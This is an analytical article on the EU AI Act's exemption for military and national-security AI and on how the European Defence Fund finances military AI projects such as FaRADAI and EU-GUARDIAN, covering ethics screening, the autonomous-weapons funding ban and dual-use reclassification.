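# The European Defence Fund and the EU AI Act's exemption for military uses

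## What the AI Act exempts and what the European Defence Fund pays for

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages, the last in August 2028. The EU chose binding rules, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. The European Defence Fund (EDF) is an EU programme that pays for cross-border defence research and development from 2021 to 2027, including work on AI.

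Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Through the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU therefore helps pay for military AI that the Act does not cover. The Commission still screens EDF proposals for ethical problems, the Fund may not finance certain weapons, and the law of armed conflict binds the states that use the results.

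### How the AI Act works

The Act covers any machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition fits both a program that sorts job applications and one that picks out vehicles in drone footage. A developer's or user's obligations depend mostly on the system's purpose.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, none of which concerns weapons. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places (the last with exceptions). Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, applies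 from 2 December 2026.

Most of the Act's obligations fall on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's explanatory page *Scope and objectives*, a system can enter this category in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that EU product law already regulates, or be such a product itself, such as AI that operates robots, drones or medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas. These include employment, education, law enforcement, border control and biometrics, but not weapons.

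Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For some types of system, an independent body must carry out the assessment. The assessment must be repeated after a substantial change to the system or its purpose.

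The provider is responsible for the assessment. The Act defines the provider as the body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. If a company sells inspection software to a railway, the company is the provider and the railway is the deployer. An agency that builds a tool for its own staff is both. Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and assign a competent person to oversee it. Deployers that are public authorities must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

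Two more terms determine when these duties begin. "Placing on the market" means making a system available on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. The provider sets that purpose in its own instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The main start date was to be 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did so because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028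 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by its date does not have to meet the duties until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event. Until the heavier, high-risk duties start in December 2027, exempt bodies are mainly spared the prohibitions and some transparency rules.

### Article 2(3), clause by clause

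Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* has three paragraphs, and only the middle one is the military exemption proper.

Under the exemption's opening paragraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' competence over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. A member state keeps that competence, for example, when its intelligence service hires a private firm to run its data analysis.

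The military exemption removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used, "with or without ...", exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

"Where and in so far" ties the exemption to a particular supply or use. No system is exempt as an object, once and for all. Suppose an army and a fire service both use the same image-recognition program. The army's use is outside the Act, and the fact that an army uses it does nothing for the fire service. (Recital 24 has further rules for systems with mixed or changing uses.)

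The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a mainly military purpose is not enough. It refers to what people do with the system, not what its designers intended. The European Commission's explanatory page misstates the Article's test by describing the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for the excluded purposes.

"With or without modification" covers an army that buys a commercial product off the shelf, as well as one that has it adapted.

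"Regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" means that the exemption depends on purpose, not on the organisation's legal status. An arms manufacturer, a university laboratory or a software start-up can rely on it just as a defence ministry can. This is the most important phrase for the EDF, because the fund's money goes largely to bodies that are not armed forces.

Under Article 2(1), the Act normally applies to a provider or deployer in a third country if people in the EU use the system's output. The closing paragraph of Article 2(3) exempts AI that never enters the EU market if the output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company outside Europe runs satellite images through a model on its own servers and sends only the resulting reports to a European defence ministry, neither the company nor the ministry has duties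 under the Act for doing so.

The Act defines none of the three excluded purposes. The Court of Justice of the EU has defined national security, and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou quotes the definition in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. The term covers preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures. "Military" and "defence" have no such definition, and they cover a broad range of technology. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* that the range extends well beyond "killer robots" to facial recognition software and programs that generate targets for strikes from masses of data.

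Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives the legislators' reasons for the exemptions. They based the military and defence exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and on the special character of national and EU defence policy, which is subject to public international law, a framework they considered more appropriate. They based the national security exemption on member states' sole responsibility for national security under the same article, and on the operational needs of security work and the national rules that govern it.

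### How the wording changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" from the Act. A recital limited the exemption to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The exemption did not mention national security.

In late 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the national governments sit, and its compromise text changed the exemption's wording to "military or national security purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law opposing the change, shows the two versions side by side. The presidency's justification was already close to what is now Recital 24. Its text also introduced exclusions for scientific research and for development work before a product reaches the market, and both remain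 in the Act.

ECNL, backed by European Digital Rights, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other organisations, objected that "military purposes" was undefined. The Treaty refers to military operations, assets, tasks and capabilities but does not define the phrase, and ECNL asked whether an armed force that used facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be exempt. It proposed replacing the phrase with a narrower one, "operations having military or defence implications", tied to the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL also objected that a blanket exemption for national security would let governments bring back banned systems by invoking it. It wanted any such exemption to leave EU law in force for every activity that law already covered. The legislators adopted neither proposal.

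Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou traces the governments' demand for a broader exemption than the Commission had offered to a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court of Justice held that the national security exception in EU law covers purely governmental activity. Once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches, EU rules apply and the Court can review the measure. Member states responded in 2021 by trying to write a broader exception, covering both public and private actors, into a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications. Almost the same wording later appeared in the AI Act. On this reading, the phrase "regardless of the type of entity" was a response to the Court, and Vogiatzoglou thinks it arguably contradicts the Court's case law.

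By December 2022, when the Council settled its negotiating position, the governments had added defence to the list, together with the language on types of entity and on output from abroad. Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's exclusion for exclusively military purposes but did not add one for national security. Negotiators for the two institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. According to Vogiatzoglou, Article 2(3) took its final form in the last stages of those talks. The Article includes the governments' full list of purposes and their clause on entities, and it keeps the word "exclusively" from the Commission's draft and Parliament's version. The opening sentence of Recital 24 omits that word, so on its own it would describe a wider exemption than the Article grants.

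A less noticed change concerns the word "developed". The 2021 drafts exempted systems "developed or used" for the excluded purposes, while the final text covers systems placed on the market, put into service or used for them. Under the earlier wording, a manufacturer could have argued that a system built solely for the military stayed exempt however it was later used, although the Council's recital already suggested otherwise. That argument is much harder to make under the final Article.

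The Digital Omnibus of 2026 amended two paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but left paragraph 3 unchanged.

### The European Defence Fund

*Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) established the EDF to make the European defence industry more competitive and innovative, chiefly by getting companies in different countries to work together. The Fund is supposed to reduce the tendency of Europe's national defence industries to duplicate one another's products. The Commission manages it directly, mostly through grants that consortia win in competitive calls.

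The Fund supports research actions and development actions. Research actions seek new knowledge "with an exclusive focus on defence applications". Development actions cover design, prototypes, testing, qualification and certification, for new equipment or for upgrades, but not the production or use of weapons. The Fund can pay the full cost of research. Its basic share is 20% for a prototype and 80% for testing and certification, with bonuses of up to 35 percentage points for projects that involve smaller firms or belong to the EU's framework for joint defence projects. Governments or the companies themselves must pay the rest. From the prototype stage on, the consortium must show that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology.

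A consortium normally needs at least three organisations from three different countries. Each organisation must have its seat and management in the EU or an associated country. The associated countries are Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and, since an amendment of December 2025, Ukraine. A firm controlled by an owner from any other country can take part only if the state where the firm is established approves guarantees on security and on who controls the results.

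Participants own the results of research grants, and the European Defence Fund Regulation rules out EU ownership of the results of development actions. So although the EU pays, it does not become the system's provider under the AI Act. The provider will usually be the company that supplies the system, with an army as deployer.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, including civilian work, except for testing in real-world conditions. Much of the work the EDF finances happens at this stage, so it would fall outside the Act even without the military exemption in Article 2(3). That exemption makes its main difference later, when the system goes to its users. It also affects design, because a developer with only military customers does not have to build for a future conformity assessment, as a civilian developer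 does.

Article 4 of the European Union's EDF Regulation sets the budget for 2021 to 2027 at EUR 9.453 billion in current prices. One third, EUR 3.151 billion, is for research and two thirds, EUR 6.302 billion, is for development. The Commission may shift up to 20% of either amount to the other. Commission pages often give a lower total, about EUR 7.3 billion. Most of the difference matches the EUR 1.5 billion that legislators added to the Fund in 2024 and earmarked for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, an EU scheme for investment in critical technologies. Without that sum, the budget is EUR 7.953 billion, the amount in the original 2021 Regulation. Article 4 does not account for the remaining EUR 650 million or so.

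Article 4 has no separate line for AI. It reserves between 4% and 8% of the budget, roughly EUR 380 million to EUR 760 million, for "disruptive technologies", meaning those that could radically change how armed forces operate. AI projects can compete for that money and for funding under the ordinary headings of the yearly work programmes, which include intelligence and surveillance, command and control, cyber defence, and weapons. Estimating total EDF spending on AI therefore requires adding up individual awards, and the total depends on whether one counts, for example, the whole budget of an armoured vehicle project or only the cost of the software that helps to steer the vehicle.

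## Which rules bind an AI project funded by the EDF

The Fund's award to FaRADAI (Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence) plainly counts as AI spending. The project received about EUR 18.5 million for work between 1 December 2022 and 31 May 2026, according to *Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence*, a page from ASSETS+, a European skills project for the defence industry. Military operations yield little usable training data, so the consortium set out to build models that need less of it. The European Union's official factsheet, *FaRADAI* (2022), describes frugal learning as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings, partly under its users' supervision, at a reasonable cost and without help from expert developers.

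The Spanish defence and technology company Indra is one of the partners. Indra's *FaRADAI* presents the project as a research basis for technology that industry could adopt in "future real systems". The models are meant to detect, recognise and track targets, spot anomalies and help build a picture of the situation. Indra says its tasks include anonymising data, generating synthetic training data and leading the work on explainability. FaRADAI thus produces components rather than a weapon, though someone else could later put its models into one.

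### Why the AI Act does not apply

The FaRADAI consortium applied under the Fund's first call in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The Act entered into force twenty months into the project. Even if the Act had applied from the project's first day, it would not have covered FaRADAI, for two separate reasons.

Because FaRADAI is research, it can rely on exclusions in the AI Act other than the military exemption. Article 2(8) excludes work on a system before its release, and Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Together they cover nearly everything that happens in a laboratory, civilian or military. Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so if a partner mounted a FaRADAI model on a drone and flew it over an army exercise, the consortium would probably need the military exemption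 as well. It would have a good case, since an army exercise is an exclusively military use.

The military exemption is the other reason. Article 2(11) of the EDF Regulation requires research actions to focus exclusively on defence, so the partners have declared a military purpose before they start, and the consortium can use this as evidence that the exemption applies. But the exemption depends on how people later supply or use the system, which the grant cannot settle in advance. The wording is also looser for development actions, since Article 2(12) requires only "defence-oriented" activities.

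Deleting the military exemption would therefore have changed little for FaRADAI. Even a finished target-recognition system would not have counted as high-risk merely because it recognised targets, since Annex III does not list weapons.

### The ethics check before the grant

Article 7 of the EDF Regulation partly substitutes for the AI Act by requiring every funded project to comply with EU, national and international law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and with the ethical principles reflected in that law. The Charter protects dignity, life, privacy and equality, but it contains no engineering requirements, and nobody could use it to work out an acceptable error rate for a program that picks out vehicles.

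Applicants first write an ethics self-assessment. Before the grant agreement is signed, the Commission and independent experts use this document to screen the proposal for serious ethical issues and, "where appropriate", carry out a fuller ethics assessment. The Commission must reject a proposal that it finds ethically unacceptable. If it funds ethically sensitive work, the grant agreement must specify the conditions. The partners must also obtain any approvals they need from ethics committees or data protection authorities before the relevant work begins. A project like FaRADAI would most obviously need approval to use images of identifiable people.

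A good ethics plan does not raise a proposal's score, because the award criteria in Article 12 concern matters such as excellence, innovation, competitiveness and cross-border cooperation. A proposal can still be rejected on ethical grounds.

*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for Article 36, a non-profit that works to reduce harm from weapons, describes what applicants must say about AI. A general form covers areas from embryonic stem cells to personal data and AI. Applicants whose project involves AI then follow Commission guidelines from July 2021, whose principles for military AI include human oversight, transparency, fairness and accountability. They must state which functions of a weapon system will be automated or autonomous, and whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the AI supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful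 control over the most important parts of the decision and how those affected will learn of the AI's role, though the second question suits a checkpoint better than a surveillance drone.

These are sensible questions, but a component project can answer them only in part. FaRADAI's partners could describe how a model recognises a vehicle, but they could not know which weapon, if any, would use the model, or how long the weapon's operator would have to object to a strike. The guidelines also call for assessing and mitigating risks during and after deployment, when the grant will normally have ended.

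Article 26 governs the choice of experts. The Commission recruits them through calls addressed to defence ministries and their agencies, other government bodies, research institutes, universities, and the defence industry's companies and associations. Those who work on ethics should have varied backgrounds, in particular recognised expertise in defence ethics. All experts have their security credentials validated by their home governments. The Regulation departs from the EU's general financial rules by keeping the list of experts secret, although a committee of national representatives receives it once a year. The secrecy is understandable, since foreign intelligence services would like to know who reads Europe's weapons proposals, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the rule against conflicts of interest is followed.

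### Which weapons the Fund may not finance

Under Article 10(6), the Fund may not support biological weapons or any other product or technology whose use, development or production is prohibited by international law. The article also bars the Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons that carry out "strikes against humans" without the "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and attack.

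The Commission's original proposal had no such ban. As Turek recounts, it addressed the subject only in a recital, which made the eligibility of weapons without human control depend on developments in international law. Parliament added a binding rule, the first version of which would have denied funding to any lethal autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The final wording is narrower in several ways.

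The words "possibility for" make the test depend on how engineers design a weapon rather than how an army uses it. For example, a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives at it, might have one mode in which an operator approves each strike and another in which nobody does. Human control is possible, so on a literal reading the Fund may pay for the weapon, whichever mode the army later uses. On a stricter reading, control must be possible in every mode. The Regulation does not settle which reading is correct, and it does not define "meaningful". An operator with four seconds to veto a strike has some control, but whether it is meaningful depends on what the operator can see and understand in that time.

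Because the ban is limited to "strikes against humans", it does not cover weapons that attack only objects, such as radars or ammunition depots. The text can be read either way on whether destroying a tank, which usually has a crew, counts as a strike against humans. If it does, the ban covers much of land warfare; otherwise it covers little more than weapons that target individual people.

There are also exceptions for early warning systems and for countermeasures "for defensive purposes". A missile interceptor is the easy case, because people may be too slow to approve each shot. An automatic gun that guards a base against intruders is harder, because it is defensive but its targets are people.

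None of these rules would have stopped FaRADAI. A recognition model is not itself a lethal autonomous weapon. If a government later used its own money to build the model into one, Article 10(6) would not apply, because the ban limits only what the EU budget may fund. Member states remain free to develop such weapons themselves.

Turek nonetheless considers the clause important as the first binding international act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly. All 27 governments voted for the Regulation, including some that have opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek also infers that the legislators thought existing international law insufficient, since the sentence before the clause already excluded whatever that law prohibits. The inference is reasonable but not compelling, because legislators often spell out a case to avoid later argument. Turek suggests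 that EDF officials explain to other states how they apply the test. An account of one borderline decision would clarify the clause more than further study of its wording.

The defence omnibus of October 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/2382, appears to have left the ban and the ethics procedure unchanged. It amends the EDF Regulation and several laws on chemicals. The negotiators' compromise, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not amend Articles 7, 10 or 26. *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), from the Norwegian database Europalov, reproduces the recitals of the version published on 3 November, which mention no change to the ethics checks or the weapons ban.

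The compromise text also simplifies the award criteria, removes the 80% cap on EU funding for testing and certification, and lets the Fund pay for tests in Ukraine, with effect from January 2025. Under the recitals, application procedures for small firms should be much shorter. Article 7 does not list the AI questions, so the Commission can decide whether a shorter procedure would still include all of them.

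### What is known about the results of the ethics check

Article 29 of the EDF Regulation requires the interim evaluation to assess the ethics procedures. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) counts 514 proposals in the calls of 2021 to 2023 and 162 projects under management. These totals do not show how many proposals had ethical problems, because most unsuccessful applicants lose for other reasons. Small and medium-sized companies told the evaluators that ethics screening and assessment had brought unexpected costs, so the procedure is more than a formality for them. The Commission also reported that there were too few experts from smaller member states.

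In June 2023, Özlem Demirel, a member of the European Parliament for The Left, asked whether the Commission had ever found a project ethically unacceptable. Brunet reports in *The European Defence Fund* (2024) that the Commission gave a partial answer in April 2024, saying it had rejected none of the proposals that had received conditional ethics approval. This would be expected if the experts spot problems early and the applicants fix them, but also if the experts never refuse anybody. Distinguishing between these explanations would require seeing the conditions attached to the approvals.

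Brunet wrote the report for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, in collaboration with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT). Brunet dismisses the self-assessments as a "box-ticking exercise" and doubts that outside experts can reach an independent view when they depend on what the applicant has told them. The Commission answers that every EDF proposal undergoes an ethics review and that the funded projects comply with international law. It has also given Parliament details of two projects. EPIIC, on fighter cockpits, must follow the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary code from 2019, and its ethics review produced recommendations and conditions. EICACS, on air combat with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, uses the checklist that accompanies those guidelines. Brunet considers these checks insufficient for systems that nobody can fully explain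 or reproduce, and wants civilian ethics committees and independent experts from outside the military to examine them.

In May 2024 ENAAT filed the request *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund* for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects, including FaRADAI, from the first two calls. The Commission's defence department treated this as a request for four general documents, one of which was already public. It withheld the other three, two guidance notes on international humanitarian law and a description of its method, saying their release would seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed, and on 1 August 2024 the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered their release. According to Brunet, they contained little beyond lists of treaties and references.

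ENAAT opposes the Fund itself, so a better ethics procedure would be unlikely to change its position. Its complaint about secrecy is still strong, because Article 7 requires the Commission to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and within weeks the Commission's own Secretariat-General overruled the refusal to release documents. The released documents explain the general method, but the reviews of individual projects are still not public.

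The criticism of self-assessment is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Act also has providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The table compares the EDF's procedure with the duties that a civilian high-risk system will face.

| | EDF ethics procedure | AI Act, high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The applicants, then the Commission with unnamed experts | The provider; for some systems, an independent body |
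| When | Before the grant agreement | Before sale or first use, and again after a substantial change |
| Against what standard | The Charter, other law and ethical principles | Set requirements, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy |
| What is published | General guidance and short project factsheets | For most Annex III systems, an entry in an EU database |
| After delivery | No further ethics check by the Commission | The provider monitors the system and reports serious incidents; authorities can order its withdrawal |

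The EDF is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because outsiders review the ethics of a project before it receives any money. However, they review a plan, while the AI Act's assessment covers a finished system, with test results and technical documentation. The EDF Regulation requires no comparable ethics check of what a consortium delivers.

### After the project ends

FaRADAI's partners own the results they generated, jointly where nobody can separate their contributions. Under Article 20, national authorities get free access to a "special report" that summarises the results, the tests and the possible military uses. They may use it only for their armed, security or intelligence forces. A partner must tell the Commission before it transfers ownership of its results, or grants an exclusive licence to them, outside the EU and the associated countries. The Commission can demand its money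 back if the deal would harm European security interests.

Article 23 contains a similar rule for development actions, and the omnibus limits that rule to transfers within three years of the final payment. The omnibus also requires companies to negotiate access to a project's results with the governments that co-financed it. None of these provisions concerns how an army uses the technology.

The European Commission often does not see the work it has paid for. Member states may set the security rules for a project's classified information, and the Commission acknowledges in its evaluation that it has accepted arrangements that give it no automatic access to documents and results. Its project officers call this a considerable challenge, and tracking results after a project ends is even harder. Officials can hardly check whether a consortium kept its ethical promises if they cannot read its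 deliverables.

From here on, the rules are mostly national. If an army wants FaRADAI's recognition software in a reconnaissance drone, it sets the requirements in a procurement contract with the company that installs the software. The army could demand the documentation and accuracy tests that the AI Act prescribes for civilian systems, but the Act does not require it to. A national authority then certifies the drone against the applicable regulations. For aircraft, these mainly concern flight safety, and a drone can fly safely even if its software mistakes tractors for tanks.

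The European Defence Agency, through which the EU's defence ministries cooperate, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in May 2025. The paper is guidance, so a ministry that wants a supplier to follow it has to write it into the contract.

The law of armed conflict also requires states to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds all EU member states, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins at the study stage, so a government could start its review while an EDF project is still running. The Protocol does not prescribe a method for the review or require states to publish the outcome.

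It is debatable whether recognition software in an unarmed drone needs such a review. The case for a review is much stronger if the software's output helps to select targets. Frugal learning adds a difficulty, because a model that keeps adapting in the field may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers reviewed it.

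## When a military AI system comes under the AI Act

Suppose an army buys a reconnaissance drone with FaRADAI's recognition software and later lends it to a civil protection agency to search for people stranded by a flood. The exemption does not cover the agency's use because it is not military, even though the drone and software are unchanged. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act addresses this situation and two related ones. Recitals explain a law's articles and are not binding by themselves, but this one mostly makes explicit what the word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) already implies.

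### The rules for mixed and changing uses

Applying the recital means asking for which purposes the supplier put the system on the market or into service, and for which purpose somebody is using it now.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? | Who must ensure compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier provides a system only for military, defence or national security purposes, and someone then uses it for another purpose, even temporarily | Yes, to the new use; the military use stays exempt | Whoever uses it for the new purpose, unless the system already complies |
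| The supplier offers a system from the start for both military and civilian or policing purposes | Yes, to the system as supplied and to its civilian use; armed forces may still use it outside the Act | The provider |
| The supplier offers a civilian or policing system, and armed forces take it up, with or without modification | Not to the military use; civilian sales and uses remain covered | Nobody for the military use; the provider and civilian deployers as usual |

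Once the Act applies, its requirements depend on how the system is used, as with any other AI. Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not mention spotting flood victims, but software that ranked which victims rescuers should reach first might count as high-risk. If the police borrowed the drone to recognise suspects' faces in a passing crowd, the ban on real-time biometric identification would apply, subject to its narrow exceptions.

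When a military system changes purpose, the recital gives the user a duty that the Act otherwise gives to the provider. But a user such as a police force has no records of how a defence company trained its model. Article 25(1) partly explains how this is meant to work. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. Under Article 25(2), which the European Union rewrote in the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

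A defence supplier can avoid that duty in two ways. The duty does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that nobody is to turn the system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in a manual is enough to specify this. A company that has sold only to armed forces can also argue that the Act never applied to its sales, so it was never a "provider" with a duty to hand anything over. The police force would then need a conformity assessment that it could not carry out, and could not lawfully use the software.

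The European Commission interpreted the exclusion in its February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines concern the Act's bans and are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes of their status on its page *Prohibited practices*. They follow Recital 24 closely but add that someone must verify a military system's compliance before its civilian use begins. The civil protection agency therefore could not borrow the drone during the flood and leave the compliance check until afterwards.

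Under the guidelines, a company that offers remote biometric identification for both law enforcement and national security is the provider of a dual-use system and must make it comply with the Act. Under the same guidelines, the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's use of such a system to gather intelligence, even if the agency hires a private operator to do it.

Companies that supply both civilian and military buyers may develop a separate system for each, but the Act does not require them to, because an army can buy the version that complies. Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that these companies will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, but also doubts that a separate, non-compliant product would be profitable. If that doubt is right, some military buyers will end up with software that meets the civilian rules only because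 the supplier did not want to maintain two versions.

### EU-GUARDIAN and a hypothetical power grid

Whether the AI Act applies to a military system can depend on the details of its civilian use, as with EU-GUARDIAN, a project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. The European Commission's *EU-GUARDIAN* (2022) factsheet gives the cost as EUR 13,454,545, all covered by the EDF. Indra led the consortium of ten, which included Airbus Cybersecurity, Leonardo and the University of Murcia. According to the *EU-GUARDIAN* page of CyberDataLab, a research group at Murcia, the project ran from December 2022 to November 2025. The grant covered research, studies and design, and Indra Group expected the first proofs of concept in late 2025, so a product for sale would have needed further work.

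If a member of the consortium turned the results into a product and sold it under its own name to the operator of a civilian power grid, the purpose would no longer be exclusively military. The Act would then apply, and the seller would be the provider. If an army instead passed its own copy to the grid operator during an emergency, the grid operator would have to ensure compliance.

It is much harder to say whether the software would be high-risk. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. Under Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, a component intended solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of software that monitors a grid's communication networks for suspicious traffic and alerts the security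 staff, which is very close to EU-GUARDIAN. The Commission does not consider the software in its example high-risk, but that software runs independently of the equipment that physically controls the grid.

Indra Group's *EU-GUARDIAN* page describes software that detects, mitigates and responds to threats "semi-automatically or automatically". An automatic response might lock an account on an office network, but on a power grid it might cut off a controller that operates circuit breakers, and a false alarm could black out a district. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Under that definition, a version that can act on the grid's controls is probably high-risk.

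The seller would no doubt cite Recital 55 in reply. An article outranks a recital, but the argument might still succeed because the Commission's examples come from guidelines that may change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, two months before the Digital Omnibus added an explanation of "safety function" to the definition. The examples are also hard to tell apart. Under the draft, software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not if it finds them for a human operator to check.

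If the product only raised alerts, the Act would apply but require very little, mainly that the seller and the operator support their staff's understanding of AI. Nobody would have to examine how the consortium had trained the model. A version that acted automatically would need a conformity assessment if the seller put it on the market after the high-risk duties start in December 2027. The seller would have to show that the training data met the Act's quality criteria. This could be difficult, because recordings of attacks on military networks might not represent attacks on substations well, and some might be classified. Retraining the model on data from power grids could well be easier than documenting the recordings.

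Indra's dual-use product is IndraMind, a range of AI software for security and defence. When Indra Group first presented IndraMind, it named EU-GUARDIAN among the cyber defence projects it had led and gave air traffic management as an example of a civil application. At the launch in October 2025, Indra Group described IndraMind as a business unit with 3,000 staff and a turnover of more than EUR 300 million, and listed border surveillance, emergency management and the protection of critical infrastructure among its uses. Indra Group did not mention reusing EU-GUARDIAN's code or data in either announcement.

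Indra offers IndraMind to both military and civilian markets, so under Recital 24 it must ensure that the products it supplies for both purposes comply with the AI Act. A module it sells only to armed forces need not comply. The recital does not specify whether such a module and its civilian counterpart are one system or two if they share the same trained model.

### Where national security meets policing

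The exemption is harder to apply to border surveillance than to a power grid, because soldiers and border guards may use the same equipment on the same night. Soldiers who watch a drone's video for saboteurs from a hostile state are using it for defence or national security. The Act does cover border guards who use the same video to find people crossing without permission, because that is border control, and Annex III lists AI that detects people in that context.

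According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers all police use of AI to fight crime or protect public security, as well as the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. Road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security either.

Public security is hard to distinguish from national security. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in much the same terms, by reference to serious threats to society's fundamental interests, and that terrorism can fall under both. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice distinguished them by the nature and seriousness of the threat, separating threats to national security from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions, disturbances or serious crime. Vogiatzoglou reads this as partly a matter of time, since a threat to national security must be present or foreseeable. A company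 about to put a camera system on the market cannot apply this test as a judge could in a particular emergency, because it does not know which threats its customers will face.

Governments have a reason to stretch the term "national security", because the same face recognition system can be prohibited when the police use it and exempt when an intelligence agency does. Vogiatzoglou expects some governments to try, perhaps by applying the term to border management, and cites the Pegasus scandal, in which governments invoked national security to justify using spyware.

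The Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly. In *Privacy International* (2020), it held that a national security purpose does not by itself free a state from EU law. Constantino and van der Linden draw on *La Quadrature du Net* to argue that the Treaty did not oblige the legislators to exempt national security or defence from the AI Act.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the EU had no choice, but it is less useful to someone who wants the Act applied to, say, a private company that runs border cameras for an intelligence service. Article 2(3) exempts that work regardless of who carries it out, so the Court would have to read the clause more narrowly than it is worded or set it aside. Vogiatzoglou thinks the case law would take precedence over the Act if the two conflicted. But both judgments concerned communications data and national security, while most EDF projects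 rely on the words "military" and "defence" in the exemption.

Data protection law covers some of the uses that the AI Act exempts. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, it exempts national security work only where the bodies involved are purely governmental. If the intelligence service's AI used images that a private company had collected, neither the company nor the service could treat those images as outside EU law, even if the AI Act did not apply.

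### Models, data and know-how

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems" and does not mention models. This matters because the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, separately from the systems that other companies build on them. Model providers have duties on documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, risk management. Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that these duties have applied since August 2025 to models placed on the market from then on. They will apply to older models from August 2027.

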